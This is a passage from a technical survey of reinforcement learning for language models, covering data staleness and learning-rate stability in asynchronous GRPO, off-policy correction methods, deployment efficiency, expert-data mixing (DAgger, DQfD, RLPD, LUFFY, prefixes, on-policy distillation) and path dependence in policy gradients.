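| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
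| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Every stable run in the table has $S\eta \le 1.6 \times 10^{-6}$, and every collapsed run has $S\eta \ge 3.2 \times 10^{-6}$. So the largest safe learning rate is roughly proportional to $1/S$. In longer runs of the 3B model with $S = 32$, training was still stable after about 1,400 updates at $\eta = 8 \times 10^{-8}$, where $S\eta = 2.56 \times 10^{-6}$, which narrows the gap between the two bounds.

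If $S$ is doubled from 8 to 16 in the stable run with $\eta = 2 \times 10^{-7}$, training collapses after 160 updates. Halving the learning rate to $10^{-7}$ makes it stable again, but each update then moves the model half as far. To accumulate a total learning rate of $10^{-4}$, the original run needs 500 updates and the new one needs 1,000, so both need about 62 refreshes. If progress depends on the accumulated learning rate, doubling the interval at the edge of stability saves no refreshes and requires twice as many answers, so any gain has to come from keeping the processors busy.

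The time to collapse follows a different rule. In every collapsed Llama run, the number of updates before collapse times the learning rate was $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$, regardless of $S$. This agreement is less exact than it looks, because Song and colleagues recorded collapse only at refreshes. With $S = 32$ and $\eta = 10^{-6}$, the learner could have failed anywhere in the first 32 updates. The recorded times are compatible with any common value between about $2.9 \times 10^{-5}$ and $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$.

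They explain this with a feedback model. Old data bias the update, and above the threshold this bias reinforces the direction in which the learner is already moving. Once successive steps point the same way, the optimizer's scaling makes the learner move a nearly constant distance per unit of learning rate. Training collapses when the learner leaves the region where improving GRPO's objective reliably improves the reward. The model fits both rules, but it remains a hypothesis because the experiments measured rewards and gradients rather than the distance travelled.

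A run can still collapse after a long period of rising reward. At $S = 32$, cutting the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ only delayed the collapse from 32 updates to 320, but reducing it by a further fifth seems to have prevented it.

### How general the two rules are

The constants depend on the set-up. Qwen3-8B, trained on different data with $S = 16$, also collapsed at times proportional to $1/\eta$, but took twice as long as the Llama models. In *Stale but Stable*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) refreshed a 30-billion-parameter model every 8 steps at $\eta = 10^{-6}$, and plain GRPO did not collapse until step 429.

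The claim that $S$ doesn't affect the time to collapse has weaker support. In *GAC*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model that collapsed after about 220 updates at a lag of 8, 150 at 16 and 130 at 32. This is consistent with the feedback model, in which the time to collapse depends on $S$ until the steps have fully lined up.

Independent theoretical work also supports the importance of the product of lag and learning rate. He et al. proved a convergence bound for their own variant of GRPO, in which the part due to lag is proportional to $\eta^4$ times the average fourth power of the lag. If every answer has lag $k$, this is $(k\eta)^4$. Because of the fourth power, even rare long delays can greatly increase the bound. If all answers are 10 updates old, the average fourth power is 10,000. If nine in ten are fresh and the tenth is 100 updates old, the average lag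 is still 10, but the average fourth power is 10 million. The bound is only an upper limit on the harm, but it suggests that a system's average lag can be misleading.

### Methods that adapt to lag

If collapse comes from successive updates reinforcing each other, a trainer can check for it by comparing each gradient with the previous one. GAC, the method of Xu and colleagues, does this. When the two gradients point in similar directions, it shrinks the part they share, and when they are too similar, it skips the update. At a lag of 16, Qwen3-8B averaged 53.7 per cent on seven mathematics tests with GAC and 48.0 per cent with plain GRPO. Synchronous training gave 53.8 per cent.

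This advantage disappeared at longer lags. In a simulation by He and colleagues, longer answers arrived later, and the average lag was about 140 to 160 updates. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests, with several answers sampled per problem.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.6% | 28.0% | 36.1% |
| GAC | 21.5% | 28.8% | 35.6% |
| VCPO | 38.8% | 33.6% | 43.6% |
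| TIC-GRPO | 37.8% | 51.8% | 58.0% |
| GMC-GRPO | 41.5% | 56.2% | 59.6% |

VCPO, from *Stable Asynchrony*, reduces the learning rate as the effective sample size falls. TIC-GRPO and GMC-GRPO both use one importance ratio for the whole answer. TIC-GRPO drops every answer whose ratio exceeds a cap, while GMC-GRPO, the paper's own method, caps the average ratio of a group. Suppose four answers have ratios of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 6, and the cap is 1.2. TIC-GRPO drops the last answer, while GMC-GRPO multiplies all four ratios by 0.6, which lowers their average from 2 to 1.2 and preserves their relative weights. The large gap between these two methods and GRPO suggests that at such lags the correction for old data matters more than the direction of successive steps.

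Yang and colleagues adapt the clip to each token. They point out that with a lag of 8, most tokens' probabilities barely change while a few change a lot. Their method, SAT, tightens the clip for the tenth of tokens in a batch whose probabilities have changed most. A token whose probability has changed by twice the cut-off for that tenth gets a fifth of the normal room to move further away. The method also works with GSPO, which uses one ratio per answer.

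In the experiments, the best version of SAT scored 35.8 per cent on the AIME 2024 competition at a lag of 1 and 34.8 per cent at a lag of 8. It also made the trainer send each token through the same parts of the network as the inference engine did. GSPO with this routing but without SAT scored 34.0 and 33.1 per cent. AIME has 30 problems and each model attempted each problem 8 times, so the difference at a lag of 8 is about 4 correct answers out of 240. The stronger evidence for SAT is that its runs didn't collapse at that lag, while those of plain GRPO and GSPO did.

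### A few large rounds

Other designs create long lags on purpose by collecting a large dataset with a frozen policy, training on it for a long time and then repeating. This is the lazy deployment schedule from the theory of performative prediction.

In iterated filtering, a model writes many answers, trains on the successful ones and then writes the next set. The earlier rounds of retraining followed this procedure, with a two-action policy that initially chose action A 10 per cent of the time. The reward for A is twice the reward for B, so each round doubled the odds of A.

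With unlimited data, a single round could achieve the same result by weighting each record by the fourth power of its reward. New rounds help when data is limited because they make good rollouts common enough to learn from. About 10 of 100 records from the first policy are As, compared with about 47 of 100 from the policy that generates the fourth dataset.

Iterative preference training does the same with pairs of answers. For example, Zhang and colleagues compared three rounds of DPO with offline training. Lanchantin and colleagues tested schedules between offline and fully online, and found that occasional refreshes worked about as well as refreshing after every update.

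*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (Tian, Xie and Wei, 2026) took this approach much further with policy gradients. Its method, μ-GRPO, has four stages. In each, the frozen model writes 8 answers to each of about 33,000 problems, and the trainer then makes 1,024 updates on them. Standard GRPO, with new answers every 4 updates, would switch between writing and training 1,024 times over the same run. Each switch requires copying the parameters from one program to the other. Systems that switch often also keep the trainer's data in memory during writing, which leaves less memory for writing many answers at once.

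Plain GRPO performs poorly on this schedule. As the learner moves away from the frozen policy, more tokens fall outside the clip range of 0.8 to 1.2 and stop contributing to the gradient, so accuracy levels off. Widening the range to 0–5 restored fast learning at first, but training then collapsed.

Tian and colleagues traced the collapse to wrong answers that the learner had almost stopped writing. Suppose training has made one token in a wrong answer 10,000 times less likely than it was under the frozen policy, while the next token is as likely as before given the text so far. The exact importance ratio for reaching and writing that next token is 0.0001, but GRPO gives it a ratio of 1. The learner therefore keeps making large changes to how it continues a text that it almost never writes. Removing only the unlikely tokens from training didn't prevent the collapse, but removing the tokens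 after them did. μ-GRPO drops the whole of a wrong answer if any of its tokens has a ratio below 0.0001. On average, this removed 0.2 to 4 per cent of tokens, depending on the model.

The table compares average accuracy on five mathematics tests and total training time.

| Model | GRPO, refresh every 4 updates | GRPO, four stages | μ-GRPO, four stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.6%, 22.7 h | 18.3%, 19.3 h | 22.9%, 18.6 h |
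| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3%, 23.7 h | 41.8%, 17.9 h | 48.0%, 18.1 h |
| Qwen3-Base-1.7B | 29.5%, 20.5 h | 25.5%, 13.3 h | 29.7%, 12.4 h |
| Qwen3-Base-8B | 50.3%, 58.2 h | 41.2%, 23.6 h | 48.2%, 25.9 h |
| DeepSeek-7B | 66.1%, 61.9 h | 60.2%, 54.5 h | 68.6%, 51.3 h |

The paper's headline figure is a speedup of about two, but the average for complete runs is 1.53. On DeepSeek-7B, μ-GRPO reached GRPO's accuracy 2.2 times as fast, which is the figure given in the introduction. The largest time saving in the table, for Qwen3-Base-8B, came with a drop of 2.1 points. On a programming task, μ-GRPO took 46 hours and scored 38.6 per cent, while GRPO took 99 hours and scored 39.3 per cent.

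These runs also show that the stability threshold depends heavily on the set-up. With a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and 1,024 updates per stage, the product $S\eta$ is about 320 times the smallest value at which the Llama models collapsed, yet plain GRPO levelled off on Qwen2.5-Math-7B instead of collapsing. Even the standard schedule has an $S\eta$ slightly above that value, and it worked on one of the same Llama models. The two studies differ in batch size, training problems and KL penalty, and it is unclear which difference matters.

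Tian and colleagues also varied the number of stages for Qwen2.5-Math-7B while keeping the total at 4,096 updates. Average accuracy was 47.3 per cent with eight stages, 48.0 with four, 46.1 with two and 45.7 with one. The single-stage run is offline training on the starting model's answers. The four-stage run, which refreshed the answers three times, scored 2.3 points higher.

### Counting deployments

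Researchers have also treated reducing the number of refreshes as a goal in itself. Each new policy put on a robot or into a hospital may require safety checks, while collecting more data with an approved policy may be easy. In 2020, Matsushima and colleagues proposed judging algorithms by how many different policies they use to collect data, which they called deployment efficiency. Their method learned to control simulated robots with 5 to 10 deployments, where standard methods use hundreds or more. By this measure, a run of 4,096 updates needs 4,096 deployments if fully on-policy, 1,024 if it refreshes every 4 updates, 4 under μ-GRPO and 1 if offline.

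A learner can avoid many deployments by changing its policy less often as its data grow. If it reconsiders its choice in a situation only when the number of visits has doubled, a million visits lead to about 20 reconsiderations. In 2019, Yu Bai and colleagues used such a schedule for Q-learning. For games of $H$ steps with $n$ situations and $m$ actions, they proved that the policy changes at most on the order of $H^3 nm \log K$ times over $K$ games, counting a change separately for each situation and step. The average loss per game, compared with the best policy, still goes to zero. They also proved that any algorithm whose average loss goes to zero needs on the order of $Hnm$ changes, because a policy without randomness takes only one action in each situation and has to change to try the others.

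Larger batches can't always replace new deployments. Suppose a lock has 40 dials in a row, each with ten settings, and only one setting on each dial lets the player go on to the next. The player sees how far each attempt gets. Of 10,000 random attempts, about 10 pass the third dial and 1 passes the fourth. In the next round, the player can set those dials correctly and explore from there, so opening the lock takes roughly 10 to 13 rounds of 10,000 attempts. Opening it in a single round would take about $10^{40}$ attempts.

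In 2022, Jiawei Huang and colleagues proved that when rewards and transitions are linear in $d$ known features, the number of deployments must grow in proportion to $H$, apart from logarithmic factors, even with large batches. If each deployed policy is deterministic, the number must grow in proportion to $dH$. They also gave algorithms that achieve these rates.

In the worst cases, the starting policy almost never finds the reward. A pretrained language model already solves many of its training problems some of the time, which may be why one to four rounds achieved so much in the μ-GRPO experiments. Problems it never solves are more like the lock.

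### Delay and stability

In all these designs, the learner still determines its later data, but with a delay. Under μ-GRPO, the learner influences its data only at the three refreshes after the start of the run. Between refreshes it learns offline, so a mistake it develops just after one can go uncorrected for a thousand updates.

A simple calculation shows why delay calls for smaller steps. Suppose the learner has an error $e_t$ and corrects a fraction $a$ of the error visible in its data, which are $k$ updates old:

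$$e_{t+1} = e_t - a\,e_{t-k}.$$

With fresh data and $a = 1.2$, an error of 1 becomes $-0.2$, then $0.04$, and soon shrinks to almost nothing. With data one update old, an error that has been at 1 for a while becomes $-0.2$, then $-1.4$, $-1.16$, $0.52$ and $1.91$. The learner bases its second correction on an error that the first has already removed, so it overshoots by more each time.

The error shrinks to zero only if $a < 2\sin\!\big(\pi/(4k+2)\big)$. This limit is 2 with fresh data, 0.18 at a lag of 8, 0.095 at 16 and 0.048 at 32, so doubling a long lag roughly halves the largest safe step. Song and colleagues propose a different mechanism, in which the bias reinforces the learner's drift, but it leads to the same trade-off between lag and step size.

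Lag did not cause this harm in the coin example, because each round of retraining replaced the old estimate instead of adding a correction to it, and the old data shifted the new estimate only slightly. A learner that makes many small corrections has to make them more slowly when its data are old.

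## Mixing in expert data

Long lags delay the learner's influence on its data, while adding data from an expert, such as a person, a planning program or a stronger model, reduces it. Each training record pairs a situation with an action or label, and the two can come from different sources, so how much influence remains depends on the source of each.

| | The expert supplies the actions or labels | The learner supplies the actions |
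|---|---|---|
| **The expert chooses the situations** | imitation of demonstrations | expert prefixes that the learner continues |
| **The learner chooses the situations** | DAgger, on-policy distillation | ordinary on-policy training |

With expert prefixes, the expert chooses only where the learner starts. The learner's own actions determine the situations after that.

### Compounding error

Plain imitation, or behaviour cloning, trains a policy to predict the expert's action in situations that the expert reached. When the policy is then used to choose actions, a mistake can lead to a situation the expert never reached, where the policy is likely to make more mistakes.

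Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each mistake costs 1, and the imitator errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each step while it is still on the expert's path. In the worst case, it errs at every step after its first mistake. A first mistake at step $t$ then costs $T-t+1$, so the expected total is at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon\,(T-t+1) = \frac{\epsilon\,T(T+1)}{2},$$

which grows with the square of $T$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, the imitator makes 4.9 mistakes on average in 100 steps and 18.8 in 200. If it returned to the path after every mistake, it would make only 0.1 and 0.2.

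Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation) to prevent this. The first round is ordinary imitation. In each later round, the current policy acts, the expert labels every situation the policy reaches with the right action, and the new records join the dataset. The next policy trains on all the data so far.

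If a policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations it reaches itself, its extra cost over $T$ steps is at most $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately after. The bound follows from starting with the expert in control of the whole task and handing the learner one more step at a time. Each handover changes a single action, in a situation that the learner reached. The learner and expert disagree there with average probability $\epsilon$, and a disagreement adds at most $u$, so the $T$ handovers add at most $uT\epsilon$ in total. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $u = 2$, the bound is 0.2 for 100 steps and 0.4 for 200.

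This linear growth depends on mistakes being recoverable. If a robot can fall off a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is again quadratic. The two values of $\epsilon$ also refer to different situations, and the expert may be harder to match in the situations that the learner's mistakes lead to. DAgger's guarantee assumes that a single policy can match the expert well on the data from all rounds together. It also requires a loss that curves upwards everywhere, a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, and an expert who can label any situation on request.

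Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game with a human expert. More demonstrations did not help plain imitation, because the expert's laps were all similar and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each one lap long, the kart no longer fell off the track. In a Super Mario game, the imitator often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them, so its data contained no examples of getting unstuck.

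### The growing dataset

After $n$ rounds of equal size, each round makes up $1/n$ of DAgger's dataset. After 20 rounds, the newest policy's situations are 5 per cent of the data. If a tenth of those situations show a new kind of mistake, they make up only 0.5 per cent of the next policy's training data. However, 95 per cent of all the situations came from successive versions of the learner.

This dilution slows corrections but makes training steadier. In the Mario experiments, a related method that fully replaced its policy in every round was unstable. The same method did about as well as DAgger at reading handwritten words, where the learner's earlier predictions affect only one part of the input, the previous letter. DAgger's guarantee relies on low regret, as does Farina and Perdomo's stability theorem, and both hold for a policy drawn at random from all the rounds. DAgger's guarantee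 also holds for the best policy among them, but not necessarily for the last.

### Whether imitation needs the learner's own situations

The expected number of mistakes can grow linearly, rather than quadratically, with the length of the task. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that when a learner imitates using the logarithmic loss, which is ordinary likelihood training, a given number of demonstrations can limit the probability of deviating anywhere in a run, whatever its length. With that probability held fixed, doubling the example task to 200 steps would halve $\epsilon$ to 0.0005 and raise the expected number of mistakes from 4.9 to 9.7.

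Their result assumes that the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, and that the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly and uses the same parameters at every step. Under these assumptions, no interactive method can do better in general. If the expert acts randomly, growth can be quadratic again.

*Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) argues that the comparison depends on how one counts the expert's effort. Foster and colleagues count whole demonstrations. If one counts each labelled situation instead, a version of DAgger that asks for one label per round provably beats plain imitation when mistakes are easy to recover from. In simulated robot tasks, interactive labels also gave better results as long as they didn't take much more effort than ordinary ones.

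### Demonstrations in the replay buffer

An agent that only imitates an expert doesn't use rewards, so it cannot learn from them that the expert plays poorly. In *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (DQfD), Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) combined expert data with rewards. They recorded between 5,574 and 75,472 human transitions for each of 42 Atari games. The network first trains on these alone, then starts to play and adds its own transitions to the buffer without ever replacing the demonstrations.

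Q-learning on demonstrations alone would suffer from extrapolation error, so DQfD adds a loss for each demonstrated action $a_E$:

$$\max_a \big[Q(s,a) + l(a_E,a)\big] - Q(s,a_E),$$

where $l$ is 0 for the expert's action and 0.8 for any other. The loss is zero only when the expert's action is rated at least 0.8 above every alternative. It doesn't apply to the learner's own transitions.

DQfD sets the share of expert data through prioritized replay, so the share depends on the learner's errors. A transition's priority is the sum of its error and a constant, raised to the power 0.4. The constant is 1 for demonstrations and 0.001 for the learner's own data. If both kinds have an error of 0.1, a demonstration is sampled 2.6 times as often as one of the learner's transitions. If both errors fall to zero, it is sampled 16 times as often. In a buffer with 20,000 demonstration transitions and 980,000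 others, that fall would raise the expert share from 5 to 24 per cent. In the hardest games, such as Montezuma's Revenge, DQfD replayed the demonstrations more and more often as training went on.

Over the first million steps, DQfD scored higher than a strong DQN trained without demonstrations in 41 of the 42 games. The DQN needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD eventually beat the best human demonstration in 14 games, while pure imitation stayed below the demonstrator in every game. Just filling the buffer with demonstrations at the start did worse than DQfD in both of the games where Hester and colleagues tried it.

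### Half offline and half online

*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023) introduces RLPD (Reinforcement Learning with Prior Data), which takes half of every batch from a fixed dataset and half from the learner's own replay buffer. If the dataset has 5,000 transitions and the buffer has grown to 250,000, each offline transition is sampled 50 times as often as each transition in the buffer.

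Value estimates could still diverge with the even split, so Ball and colleagues added layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network. This limits how large a value the network can give to an unseen action, but doesn't stop the learner from trying it. They also used a large group of Q-networks. RLPD matched or beat the best earlier methods on 21 tasks, in one case by a factor of 2.5. On three robot-hand tasks, it still beat earlier work when given only 22 of the 500 original trajectories, but it made no progress there without layer normalization.

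The share of offline data mattered little. A share of 25 per cent gave slightly better final results on one walking task, but slower and less consistent learning when rewards were rare. Filling the learner's buffer with a lot of mediocre data, instead of fixing the share, helped at first and then held the learner back. Ball and colleagues think this happened because the learner got too little of its own data. *Active Advantage-Aligned Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) criticizes the fixed split for ignoring which transitions are useful to the current policy, and proposes selecting those transitions instead.

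In the coin example, a constant share of fixed data moved the endpoint. Expert data need not do this in Q-learning, because the learner uses the data only to learn how the environment responded to each action, so it can use a bad demonstrator's records without becoming a bad player.

### Why both kinds of data help

Song, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid RL*, proved when such a mixture works. Their algorithm, Hy-Q, repeatedly fits a Q function to the offline data and all the online data so far, then collects more data with the greedy policy. Let $\pi^e$ be any good policy that the offline data cover, $\pi$ the learner's greedy policy and $f$ its estimated value at the start. The gap between the two policies' true values splits into

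$$V^{\pi^e} - V^{\pi} = \underbrace{(V^{\pi^e} - f)}_{\text{underrating the good policy}} + \underbrace{(f - V^{\pi})}_{\text{overrating its own}}.$$

Errors in the situations that $\pi^e$ visits bound the first part, and the offline data keep those errors small. Errors in the situations that $\pi$ visits bound the second part, and only the learner's own play reliably covers those situations. If the errors there are large, the learner has reached new situations and will learn from them. If they are small, the learner is already about as good as $\pi^e$.

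For example, in the game from the section on fixed datasets, the data covered the best policy, but Q-learning still failed because it overrated an action missing from the data. A few rounds of play would have corrected that overestimate.

The guarantee also requires that the offline share of the data not shrink toward zero as online data accumulate. Otherwise, the learner may forget the value of the situations the good policy encounters. Song, Zhou and colleagues therefore kept the offline share fixed in every update. On Montezuma's Revenge, with 100,000 offline transitions, Hy-Q learned nearly ten times as fast as an online method designed for the game. Conservative Q-learning failed on the same data, and plain imitation failed when half the data came from a random policy.

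Song, Zhou and colleagues emphasize that offline data save computation. They cite an earlier proof that offline data do not reduce the total amount of data needed when the values fit in a table. *Reward-agnostic Fine-tuning* (2023) later proved that learning from a mixture of offline and online data can also take less data.

### Expert answers in a group

GRPO learns nothing from a problem if every answer in the group is wrong, because all the advantages are then zero. LUFFY, the method in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025), adds an expert's answer to the group. Each group had seven answers from the learner and one correct answer from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of all eight.

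If the learner's seven answers are all wrong, the average reward is 0.125, so the expert's answer gets an advantage of 0.875 and each of the others gets $-0.125$. If six of the seven are right, the expert's advantage falls to 0.125, and if all seven are right it is zero. The expert always supplies one of the eight answers, but that answer has less influence on problems the learner can solve.

Expert answers often contain tokens that the learner would almost never write. The table shows how strongly three methods raise the score (the logit) of such a token, before they multiply by the advantage.

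| Learner's probability of the expert's token | Supervised training | Importance ratio | LUFFY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.225 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.069 |
| 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.009 |

Supervised training makes the largest updates on the tokens the learner finds least likely. With few examples, the model can memorize them and lose the variety in its answers that later reinforcement learning needs. Weighting by the importance ratio has the opposite problem. Yan and colleagues treat the expert's probability of each token as 1, so the ratio is just the learner's probability, $p$, and the gradient is proportional to $p(1-p)$. Training then reinforces expert tokens that are already likely under the learner and has little effect on the unlikely ones it might learn from. In their experiments, this version improved quickly but ended with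 about the same performance as on-policy training.

LUFFY replaces $p$ with $p/(p+0.1)$, which makes the push on a token of probability 0.001 about ten times as strong. The table below gives average scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Six mathematics tests | Three other tests |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 45.5% | 57.3% |
| Supervised on expert answers | 44.1% | 47.5% |
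| Supervised, then on-policy | 48.2% | 44.8% |
| On-policy with an added supervised loss | 40.1% | 46.0% |
| LUFFY | 50.1% | 57.8% |

The paper's headline gain for LUFFY is 6.4 points over earlier published models, but the gain over its own on-policy run is 4.6 points. The clearest benefit came with Llama-3.1-8B on hard problems, where on-policy rewards fell to zero while LUFFY's kept rising.

### Expert prefixes

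Another way to handle unlikely tokens is not to train on them. *Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the learner a problem and the beginning of a correct solution. The learner writes the rest and is trained only on what it wrote. The method, PrefixRL, mixes these problems with the original ones. *POPE* (2026) does something similar with solutions from humans or other sources.

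The lock with 40 dials from the previous section shows why prefixes help. If the expert sets the first 39 dials, a random guess opens the lock one time in ten. Once the learner knows the last dial, the expert sets only 38, and the chance is again one in ten. Working backwards takes about 400 attempts on average, even if the learner is told only whether the lock opened. Setlur and colleagues prove that, for some problems, the gap between learning with and without prefixes is exponential, as it is for the lock. They also prove that the best policy for the mixed objective is also best for the original problems, provided that the prefixes come from correct solutions that the learner's network could produce.

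In most of the PrefixRL experiments, the "expert" was the starting model itself, sampled on each hard problem until it produced a correct answer. PrefixRL reached the same training reward as supervised training followed by reinforcement learning with half the computation, including the computation used to find those answers. Training only on problems with prefixes also improved performance without them, and the learner often ended up using a different strategy from the one in the prefix.

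### On-policy distillation

Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, to match a larger one, the teacher. In the off-policy version, the student imitates the teacher's answers. In the on-policy version, the student writes the answers and the teacher grades every token. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 article, acknowledges its debt to DAgger. The advantage of each token is

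$$\hat A = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\text{token}) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(\text{token}),$$

with both probabilities conditional on the text that the student has written so far. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the advantage is $-3.9$. If the teacher gives it 0.6, the advantage is $+0.18$. On average, this reduces the KL divergence from the student to the teacher. Unlike DAgger, the method discards old rounds, so the newest data keep their full influence.

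Thinking Machines Lab started with an 8-billion-parameter student that had trained on 400,000 of a teacher's answers and scored 60 per cent on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation raised this to 70 per cent in about 150 updates. The lab estimates that further off-policy training would need about 2 million answers in total to reach the same score, at 9 to 30 times the computation. This extrapolation is less certain than the measured scores. The Qwen team had earlier reported 74.4 per cent after 1,800 processor-hours of on-policy distillation, compared with 67.6 per cent after 17,920 hours of reinforcement learning.

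A model that Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned on a fixed set of the model's own answers got worse at following instructions, possibly because the answers became off-policy as the model changed. On-policy distillation avoids this problem because the student keeps generating new answers and the teacher stays fixed.

In on-policy distillation, the teacher grades only what the student writes, so the loss puts little direct pressure on the student to learn teacher behaviour that the student never tries, as *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes. This is one reason to train the student to imitate the teacher's answers first. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* adds that the two models need compatible ways of reasoning, and that a higher-scoring teacher doesn't help unless it has capabilities new to the student.

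Some methods use the student as its own teacher by showing one copy of it an expert demonstration. The expert then affects the labels only indirectly. *CV-OPD* (2026) warns that a teacher with access to the solution can leak the answer to the student.

The evidence is mixed on how much it matters to train on situations the student itself reaches. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) derives the quadratic worst case for language models that imitate a teacher's text. But *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) found that well-tuned off-policy distillation recovered the skills of several teachers about as well as on-policy distillation. It also cites work in which models that share a starting point with their teacher gained no clear advantage from on-policy distillation. Such a student may rarely stray far enough from the teacher's text for errors to compound.

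### How large a share the learner needs

The learner supplies half of each batch in RLPD and seven of every eight answers in LUFFY. In on-policy distillation, it writes all the text and a teacher provides the labels. Whether a much smaller share of learner data could correct the learner's mistakes depends partly on how often it makes them.

Suppose a Q-learner overrates an action and takes it in 1 per cent of its steps. If a tenth of each batch of 256 comes from its own recent play, it samples the mistake about once every four updates. If the mistake occurs once in 10,000 steps, it samples it about once every 390 updates. The expert data may contain no example of the mistake, but they don't contradict the correction, so having only a small share of its own data mostly slows the correction. This is consistent with the tandem experiments on Atari, where 10 to 20 per cent of self-generated data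 closed much of the gap.

A small share of expert data is riskier when the data also pull the policy towards the expert's actions. More training doesn't remove a constant pull, just as it didn't remove the effect of fixed data in the coin example. That may be why adding a supervised loss to on-policy training lowered the mathematics score from 45.5 to 40.1 per cent. In LUFFY, the pull on a problem disappears once all the learner's own answers are correct.

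## Fresh on-policy sampling

In ordinary on-policy training, the learner's current policy generates all the data, and each batch is discarded once that policy is replaced. The data therefore depend on the learner as much as possible. This dependence corrects the learner's mistakes quickly, but it also lets chance variations in the learner's behavior affect what it trains on next.

### A choice between two equal actions

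Suppose actions A and B both earn a reward of 1. A softmax policy keeps a score for each action, $u_A$ and $u_B$, and picks A with probability

$$p = \frac{e^{u_A}}{e^{u_A}+e^{u_B}}.$$

Both scores start at 0, so $p = 0.50$. The learner makes a policy-gradient update after every action, with step size 1 and no baseline. Taking A raises $u_A$ by $1-p$ and lowers $u_B$ by the same amount. Taking B raises $u_B$ by $p$ and lowers $u_A$ by $p$.

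If the first action is A, the scores become 0.5 and $-0.5$, and $p$ rises to 0.73. The learner is now more likely to take A again. Another A would raise $p$ to 0.82, while B would lower it to 0.39. After ten As in a row, $p$ is 0.95. The first ten actions are all the same in 33 per cent of runs, compared with 0.2 per cent for a fair coin.

The rewards favour neither action, so the average on-policy update is zero, as in Marek and Ryabinin's thought experiment. Averaged over many runs, the gap $u_A - u_B$ stays at zero, but individual runs can move far in opposite directions and stay there for a long time. At $p = 0.95$, choosing A again changes the gap by only 0.09. The learner chooses B only about once in 22 choices, and even less often if it keeps choosing A, although a single B would lower $p$ to 0.75.

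Now apply the same uncorrected rule to a fixed dataset in which half the records show A and half show B. Each A raises the gap by $2(1-p)$ and each B lowers it by $2p$, so the expected change is

$$0.5 \cdot 2(1-p) - 0.5 \cdot 2p = 1-2p.$$

At $p = 0.73$ this is $-0.46$, which pulls the policy back towards 0.5. A streak of As in the random draws still moves the learner, but doesn't make the next draw more likely to be A.

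Training is path-dependent if chance events early in a run can have a lasting effect on its course, even with the same starting point, rewards and update rule. The on-policy run is path-dependent, while runs on the fixed dataset all return to the same neighbourhood. Neural networks can also be path-dependent on fixed data, because their losses have many low points. In the two-action example, however, on-policy sampling produces runs that appear to have learned to prefer opposite actions, even though the expected reward $J(\theta)$ is completely flat.

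### Baselines and premature commitment

A baseline of 1 would make every update in the example zero. A baseline of 2 would give updates of the same size as no baseline but in the opposite direction, so taking A would lower $p$ from 0.50 to 0.27, and the learner would probably take B next.

In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) call these two tendencies committal and non-committal. They mainly studied the natural policy gradient, a variant that, for a softmax policy, divides each update by the probability of the action taken. In a problem with three actions worth 1, 0.7 and 0, they compared the baseline that makes the updates least noisy with baselines 0.5 higher and 0.5 lower. The higher and lower baselines give equally noisy updates, but all 15 runs with the higher one ended at the best action, while some runs with the lower one ended at the second best.

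Some runs also got stuck with the baseline that makes updates least noisy. That baseline can fall below 0.7, and taking the second-best action then makes that action more likely. Chung and colleagues proved that a baseline between 0.7 and 1 always leads to the best action, although the updates are noisier.

An on-policy learner can commit too early to a worse action and never recover. Chung and colleagues ran the natural policy gradient 100 times at each of three step sizes, on a problem with two actions worth 1 and 0 and a baseline of $-1$. The learner settled on the worse action in 5, 14 and 22 per cent of runs, from the smallest step size to the largest. They proved that the probability of the worse action can approach 1 so fast that the learner may never take the better one again. The ordinary policy gradient takes smaller steps when the policy is nearly certain of an action. In this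 problem it eventually finds the better action, but it can favour the worse one for a long time first.

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that subtracting the policy's average reward lets the natural policy gradient reach the best policy. The updates can still be arbitrarily noisy, so the paper attributes the benefit to less aggressive updates rather than to reduced noise. GRPO subtracts an estimate of this average, so it would make no update in the equal-reward example. When rewards differ, an unlucky batch can still move the policy in the wrong direction.

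Chung and colleagues trace the problem to bad updates, which produce a worse policy that then collects worse data for the next update. To make the data less dependent on the learner, they sample from a different policy that takes every action often enough, and correct with importance ratios. They prove that if the smallest sampling probability shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt{t}$ over $t$ steps, the learner finds the best action with any bounded baseline, which pure on-policy sampling does not guarantee.

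### Actions the policy never tries

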